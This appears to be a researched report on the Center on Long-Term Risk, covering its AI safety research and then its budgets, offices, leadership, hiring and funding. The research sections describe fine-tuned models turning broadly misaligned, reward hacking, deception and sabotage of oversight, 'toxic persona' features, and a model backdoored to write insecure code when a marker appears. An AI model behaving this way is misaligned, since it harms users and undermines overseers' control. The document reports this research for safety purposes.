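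The effect was weaker when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational material, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict the effect. The paper's explanation is that becoming generally bad is a more stable and efficient solution for the model than learning to behave badly on only one task.

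CLR collaborated on that first paper, but its own people led the next two. Mia Taylor, its research director for part of 2025, was the first author of a paper on reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the user wanted. In one training example, a user asks for a glossary of financial terms and says that more terms will earn a better score. The model's answer has twenty entries but only about ten ideas, with "Inflation" followed by "Price Inflation", for example. Training on such minor cheating also produced broader misalignment, while training on similar examples without the cheating did not.

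Anders Woodruff, a summer fellow whom Taylor mentored, went further by removing bad behaviour from the training data altogether. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained models on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Several models became misaligned, while training on popular tastes had no such effect. Further tests pointed to the unpopularity of the tastes as the cause. A company therefore can't rule out the problem just by removing obviously harmful examples from its training data.

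OpenAI's follow-up made the idea of a persona more concrete. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model, which sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

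They then compared the internal activity of GPT-4o before and after training, using a tool that splits this activity into about 2.1 million features. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly, above all one they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models and traces them to recurring web stories about villains and domination. This gives some support to CLR's concern that depictions of bad behaviour in training data shape models.

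But OpenAI also found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. In its experiments, reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment. So cheating in actual training may not have the full effect that Taylor's deliberately simple examples had.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

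CLR led the research on inoculation prompting, the main remedy to come from its persona work. Researchers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples before fine-tuning, and remove it after training. The idea is that malicious text is less surprising after a request for malice, so training on it changes the model's general character less.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Inoculation Prompting* with a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model replied in English but still often used capitals.

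They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. It greatly reduced misalignment on all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. An irrelevant instruction did not help with insecure code, and neither did one that closely resembled a working instruction but did not mention the flaw in the code.

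The method also worked against a hidden trigger. The team trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a special marker and 6,000 examples of secure code without it, so that the model misbehaved only when the marker was present. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" largely prevented the misbehavior, even though it didn't identify the marker.

Tan and colleagues reported that inoculated models still misbehaved on rare occasions, and that some prompts brought the misalignment back, including, oddly, "You write secure code". In the Spanish experiment, inoculating against one habit also weakened the other, and they could not explain why. They had tested only training on example answers, so they did not know whether the method would work with reinforcement learning. A later version of the paper has a more cautious title, which uses "reduce" instead of "suppress" to describe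 the technique's effect on traits.

Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic developed the same technique at about the same time and used it on models that learned to cheat on coding tests. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Anthropic's concurrent and later work found that the technique prevents both reward hacking and the emergent misalignment that results. The later work also included reinforcement learning, which CLR's paper had left as an open question.

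### What the 2026 results changed

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026), a criticism from within CLR, considered a simpler explanation for some of inoculation prompting's success. If every training example begins with the same sentence, a model may learn to show its new habits only after that sentence. It will then look better in a test without the sentence, whatever the sentence says.

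The researchers repeated and extended seven experiments from CLR's paper and the Anthropic fellows' paper. In several of them, irrelevant statements, such as "honey never spoils", also suppressed some of what the models had learned. Inoculation prompts often weakened the desired trait as well as the unwanted one, which may explain the puzzle in the Spanish experiment. When the researchers replaced the fixed prompt with thousands of rewordings, the desired trait usually recovered, but the unwanted trait often did too. In the reward-hacking experiment, rewording removed most of the protection against misalignment.

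The insecure code experiment challenged the earlier claims most. The prompt describing general misalignment did not work at all. A prompt asking directly for insecure code worked, but it may have left the model with almost nothing to learn. Even switching between neutral system prompts from training to testing made emergent misalignment look weaker, so the problem affects the measurement of misalignment as well as the remedy.

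Riché and Warncke still thought inoculation was real, and that it was the main cause of the effect where the method works well. But they thought some of the measured effect comes from the change of prompt, and that this share varies from case to case. Their experiments used weaker models and often a single training run per data point, so the results are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

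Later research supports this middle position. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% of answers to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Relevant prompts worked better than placebo prompts, so the change of prompt cannot explain the whole reduction. But *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that a new prompt is more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour if it puts the model into an internal state similar to the one during training. The new prompt need not look like the training prompt, which makes it harder to list the dangerous prompts in advance.

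By mid-2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk had also published work on "inoculation adapters", which it presented as an improvement on prompts. Warncke contributed to a study led by researchers at another group, Truthful AI, on how models' values silently shape their answers.

### Spite

Spite is the trait closest to CLR's greatest worry, since a spiteful AI would value harming others for its own sake. In 2023 Clifton explained that even if developers fail to align an AI fully, they may be able to shape its dispositions roughly, but well enough to avoid outcomes worse than extinction.

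CLR has since run experiments on which kinds of training might make a model spiteful. The only public account is a short passage in its December 2025 review. The researchers first considered how a model's representation of goals early in training affects its later behaviour. They then tested whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, leads to spite in other settings.

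There is good reason to suspect such games, because training on them cannot distinguish a spiteful agent from a selfish one. Suppose the two payoffs always add up to *c*, so if one agent gets *x*, the other gets *c* − *x*. A spiteful agent might value its own payoff minus *k* times its opponent's, with *k* above zero. That comes to *x* − *k*(*c* − *x*), or (1 + *k*)*x* − *kc*, which rises whenever *x* rises, so the spiteful agent makes the same choices as a selfish one. They would behave differently only in other situations, where the spiteful agent would give up some of its own payoff to hurt someone.

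The review gave no results on whether models become spiteful in this way, and CLR's list of publications for the first half of 2026 contains no paper on the subject.

### The distance to s-risk

The published persona experiments mostly measure bad answers to short questions, such as a recommendation to rob a bank. To cause suffering on an astronomical scale, a system would need great power and either a lasting wish to cause suffering or a willingness to carry out terrible threats. The experiments show that training can produce malice nobody intended, which makes one route to an s-risk more believable, but they don't show that this malice would survive further training or guide a powerful agent's plans.

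The remedies also look weaker for CLR's purposes than for an ordinary developer's. A developer may be content if misaligned answers fall from 7% to 0.3%. But s-risks are rare catastrophes, so a system's behavior in unusual circumstances, such as a conflict with another AI, matters most. In those circumstances, an unfamiliar cue might bring back a suppressed trait. The earlier bargaining experiments were closer to such situations, but they used toy agents and models that are now obsolete.

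Taylor and Cook called this work "capacity-building research", meant to develop expertise and relationships with AI companies and other safety researchers, and did not promise that it would directly reduce s-risk. It did well by that standard, since OpenAI built on a paper that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had helped write and Anthropic's researchers took up the same remedy. In mid-2026 CLR decided to narrow the agenda to malevolent personas, which are closer to its original concern, and said it would publish an updated version soon.

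## Staff, location and money in the posts' figures

A small group did all of this research. No post forecast more than 13.7 full-time equivalents (FTE), a measure in which two half-time workers count as one. The early posts gave a budget, a staff forecast and the size of the reserves. Later posts left out some of these figures, but CLR's published budgets and audited accounts provide several of the missing figures.

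In the table below, the total for 2022 is twelve times the monthly spending in that year's post. The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for 2024 and *2025 Budget*, and the bank balances come from the accounts. Runway is the number of months the reserves would last at the budgeted rate of spending.

| Year | Budget | Expected FTE | Reserves and runway beforehand | Fundraising target |
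|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $925,000 | 12 | $1,400,000 (18 months) | $400,000 |
| 2020 | $994,000 | 7.4 | $1,305,000 (15 months) | $185,000, stretch goal $700,000 |
| 2021 | $1,830,000 | 13.7 | $950,000 (6.5 months) | $550,000, stretch goal $1,500,000 |
| 2022 | CHF 2,832,000 | No forecast (about 14 in post) | CHF 2,073,000 (8.8 months) | No sum named |
| 2023 | 30% below the original plan | No forecast | 6 months, after the cuts | $750,000 minimum, $2,170,000 main goal, $3,180,000 stretch goal |
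| 2024 | $2,857,119 ("median") or $3,748,286 ("budgeted") | No forecast | £2,070,934 in the bank | $770,000 |
| 2025 | £1,496,017 | No figure found | £2,520,823 in the bank | No figure found |
| 2026 | No figure found | No forecast | No figure found (goal of 12 months) | $400,000 |

### Rising costs and shrinking reserves

Dividing each budget by the staff forecast gives about $77,000 per FTE for 2019, $134,000 for 2020 and $134,000 for 2021. The 2020 budget was 7% larger than the 2019 budget but paid for 38% fewer people. In December 2019, EAF attributed the increase to the loss of its free office space in Berlin and the much higher cost of living in London. The figures fit that explanation, since a move should raise costs once and then leave them level.

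London salaries explain the larger 2022 budget less well. At CLR's own exchange rate, that budget was about $3.1 million, or roughly $220,000 for each of the fourteen people then on the team. CLR hoped to hire more people, so the planned cost per person was probably lower. CLR again attributed the larger budget mainly to London salaries, though it had moved two years earlier.

Between the posts of December 2019 and December 2020, runway fell from 15 months to 6.5, mostly because CLR planned to spend almost twice as much. At the previous year's rate of spending, the $950,000 it held in December 2020 would have lasted over eleven months. In December 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation wanted 24 months of reserves and considered giving away any excess through its grant fund. In December 2020 CLR's main goal was 12 months, and it was still 12 months in December 2025.

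In December 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported a shortfall "due to recent events". The post did not name the events, but it appeared four weeks after the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. CLR cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. Part of the saving came from gross salaries, which fell from £1,068,070 in CLR's *Budget* for 2022 to £718,366 in its *Budget* for 2023, and from employer pension contributions, which fell from £79,572 to £5,874.

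The emergency passed quickly. CLR had budgeted for £1.9 million of unrestricted income in 2023 and received £3.0 million, according to its accounts. It ended the year with a surplus of just over £1 million. But Clifton reported that uncertainty about funding had kept CLR from promptly replacing its community-building staff.

CLR's income fell from £3.04 million in 2023 to £2.31 million in 2024, while its spending rose from £2.01 million to £2.36 million, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*, from the official register for England and Wales. CLR's 2025 budget, excluding depreciation, was 29% below the median figure in its *Budget* for 2024, measured in pounds.

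By then money was probably not CLR's main constraint. It held about £2.2 million at the end of 2024, after subtracting debts and money set aside for grants, which was enough for more than seventeen months at its 2025 rate of spending. A year later it sought $400,000 to pay for new staff and computing as well as to maintain reserves.

### From Basel to London, and an expensive office

EAF worked from Basel and later Berlin, where in 2018 it moved in with Benckiser Stiftung Zukunft, a large German foundation. In late 2019 it moved its headquarters to Primrose Hill in London, with a team of six. It expected to attract and keep staff more easily there, and to work more closely with researchers in London and Oxford.

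EAF listed its handling of the announcement among the year's mistakes. It had not always explained the decision carefully, and some people who opposed the move thought EAF had not considered it properly. EAF then spent time giving them more of its reasoning.

The posts give little attention to the next move, which was costly. By the end of 2022, CLR had spent about £560,000 on improvements to a new London office in Perren Street. It gave notice on the lease and left in 2024, so it had to write off the whole sum. In its 2023 accounts, CLR predicted no other significant costs from leaving. A year later, it set aside £115,000 for dilapidations, the repairs a tenant owes at the end of a lease.

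CLR spent another £602,134 on rent and maintenance in 2024. With the dilapidations and that year's share of the write-off, the premises cost nearly £1 million, more than the £856,649 it spent on staff. Total core spending was still close to the median budget, but only because CLR spent about £400,000 less on employees than that budget allowed. For 2025, it budgeted £153,365 for its office, rent and utilities.

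In December 2023 Clifton was also considering a presence in the San Francisco Bay Area, where some staff would have moved to be near the many AI researchers. Clifton expected a decision in the first quarter of 2024 and planned to raise money for an office separately. CLR seems never to have opened one. The accounts for 2024 record a move to another London office and mention none in California, and CLR still described itself as based in London in October 2026.

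### Five kinds of leadership in seven years

At the end of 2018, Jonas Vollmer and Stefan Torges ran the Effective Altruism Foundation as co-executive directors. Vollmer left the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in June 2020. CLR was trying out a new director that December, but during 2021 it gave wide authority to a group of lead researchers instead. By early 2022, the lead researchers were Jesse Clifton, Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo. Torges ran operations. CLR thought this structure would help it grow.

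The shared leadership lasted about two years. Kokotajlo left in 2022, Torges resigned in June 2023, and Clifton became sole executive director that August. When Clifton stepped down in January 2025, Mia Taylor became research director and Tristan Cook managing director.

Taylor left the interim role after six months to join Forethought, another research organisation. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) attributed the departure largely to ethical differences, since Taylor did not hold suffering-focused views. Cook has led CLR since then, with Niels Warncke in charge of empirical research.

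Vollmer joined the board of the new British charity in July 2021 and Torges in July 2023, so two of its five trustees in 2024 had once run the organisation. Turnover was high below the directors. CLR's chief operating officer and an operations analyst both left in 2020, and three people served in succession beside Clifton in senior management during 2024.

The posts contain little on how staff felt. CLR asked them each month how much they enjoyed being part of it, and the average score was 8.0 in 2019, 7.6 in 2020 and 7.7 in 2021. Few people answered in 2021, and by the end of 2022 CLR was no longer tracking morale in numbers.

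### Hiring

EAF made two job offers in 2019. One candidate declined and the other left within months. EAF concluded that it should perhaps have hired even more slowly. In 2020, CLR hired six people for research: Cooper, Kokotajlo, Alex Lyzhov and Julian Stastny as full-time researchers, Maxime Riché as an engineer, and Jia Yuan Loke as a part-time assistant. Of the six, only Riché appears in the summer 2026 newsletter's account of current work.

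CLR also worried that the people interested in s-risks seemed disproportionately white and male, even compared with effective altruism as a whole. It scored applications without names and used a lower threshold for under-represented groups in early rounds, but found that it knew few potential applicants from those groups.

The auditors' figures suggest steady growth after that, with an average of 9 staff in the period to December 2022, 12.7 in 2023 and 17 in 2024. The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with a pay bill that fell by 9% that year. Perhaps the count includes summer fellows or others on short contracts. CLR said its community-building team was smaller by the end of 2024, partly because temporary contracts had ended.

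For 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk planned to hire one to three empirical researchers, one researcher on strategic readiness, and a community coordinator. One empirical researcher, Vili Kohonen, joined in June, but Daniel Tan, hired in 2025, had been on sabbatical at another organisation since May and might stay there. By summer the empirical team was therefore no larger in practice, and the Center had not reported filling the other two roles.

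It did try other ways of adding capacity. In June it launched a programme for research affiliates, who work independently on subjects close to or outside its main agendas. It also announced a four-week online course in August on safe Pareto improvements, partly to test potential hires.

### The summer fellowship as a measure of recruitment

CLR's most regular source of new people has been its summer research fellowship, in which participants carry out a project under a mentor. For the first fellowship, in 2020, CLR received 67 applications and made 11 offers. All 11 people accepted, but two postponed until 2021. That fellowship led directly to at least four hires and two grants.

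The summer fellowship had 14 fellows in 2021, nine in 2022 and 10 in 2023. It also ran in 2024, the year without a review. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2024* invited applications for an eight-week fellowship at its office, and the audited accounts record 10 fellows. The 2025 fellowship was therefore the sixth, although CLR's review calls it the fifth.

The number of fellows fell to four in 2025 and rose to eight in 2026. CLR reported record applications for 2025 and said it had kept the group small to protect the quality of mentoring and set a high bar. Cohort size probably depends more on how many people CLR can supervise than on how many apply.

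The fellows' later careers are better evidence. Three joined CLR permanently after the 2021 programme, and Tan did after the 2025 one. Both people who took over from Clifton were former fellows, Cook from 2021 and Taylor from 2022. Others went to groups such as Redwood Research and Rethink Priorities. CLR counts these moves in the programme's favour, but it has not systematically assessed how much difference the fellowship made to those careers.

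### A few large funders

In December 2018 EAF was getting 80% of its funding from "a very small number of donors" and wanted to broaden its support. The next year it received a grant of $1 million over two years from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

CLR then developed a closer relationship with the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a new nonprofit that aimed to improve the quality of life of future generations. In 2020, CERR promised to contribute roughly its "fair share" of CLR's costs. By the end of 2021, CLR thought it might struggle to keep operating at the same level without CERR's support. CERR later took the name Polaris Ventures and, according to CLR's accounts, became Macroscopic Ventures in early 2025.

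The accounts also show that "related parties", meaning people or organisations with close ties to the charity, provided 81% of CLR's income from July 2021 to December 2022, 54% in 2023 and 21% in 2024. This fall does not prove that CLR became more independent or found new backers, because the accounts do not name these donors and a funder can stop counting as related when a trustee leaves. Direct donations outside grants were only £172,252 in 2024, about 8% of the total, though some individual donors gave through partner charities.

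CLR's staff also advised CERR on where to give. Based partly on their recommendations, CERR committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation and gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, under Vincent Conitzer. It also put money into Anthropic. The two cooperative AI commitments together came to about six times CLR's 2022 budget. CLR's own grant fund was much smaller, with three grants totalling £128,874 in 2024.

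This advice may have done more for cooperative AI than anything CLR published. Three of CLR's staff helped set up the new foundation, which later helped pay for CLR's experiments on spite. CLR was "ambivalent" about its performance as an adviser. It was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but it had mostly looked at opportunities that came through people it already knew and had not investigated whole fields systematically. It also depended on the funder it was advising. CLR's accounts mention a conflict of interest policy, and by October 2023 it described the advice as a past activity.

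### The communication guidelines

In the same year as Open Philanthropy's grant, Nick Beckstead, then its programme officer for effective altruism, worked with EAF on two sets of guidelines for discussing the far future. Beckstead's set was for the broader community of longtermists, people who give priority to the long-term future. It encouraged them to mention beliefs and priorities that matter to those worried about s-risks, including the possibility of badly flawed futures.

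In its guidelines, EAF asked authors focused on s-risks to write about pessimistic views with more nuance, to consider stressing moral uncertainty and cooperation, and to anticipate misunderstandings. EAF felt responsible for making sure that people persuaded by its writing would also share its opposition to violence. Careless readers might take an argument that the future will contain terrible suffering as a reason to want human extinction.

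A reader objected in the comments that the exchange was lopsided. The reader argued that almost any longtermist should already regard astronomical suffering as bad, so mentioning it is a small concession. Suffering-focused authors had to present some of the best arguments against their own position and, where appropriate, note how widely effective altruists accept those arguments. The reader thought these authors were being asked to undermine their own views in return for grant money and attention to s-risks.

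Vollmer replied that under both sets, authors were asked to acknowledge moral uncertainty and the other side's arguments while representing their own views honestly. He added that balanced writing would persuade more effective altruists, and that most people EAF had consulted were in favour. The reader accepted that the deal might be fair overall but still thought the two sides were being asked for different things.

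That difference seems real, since Beckstead's guidelines asked authors to discuss an additional practical concern, while EAF's asked them to qualify their basic moral view. EAF also said it expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and cited the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. As a small organisation negotiating with a potential funder, EAF was not in an equal position. This doesn't make the advice bad, and Vollmer may be right that it helped the cause. EAF admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner.

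Vollmer promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020 and, in the worst case, drop them. CLR postponed the review, first by a few months and then into 2021. After talking to Open Philanthropy's staff, it extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022 and planned a more thorough review for that year. The December 2022 post contains no such review and mentions only that CLR's care in communicating about s-risks limits its outreach. The 2023 and 2025 reviews do not mention the guidelines.
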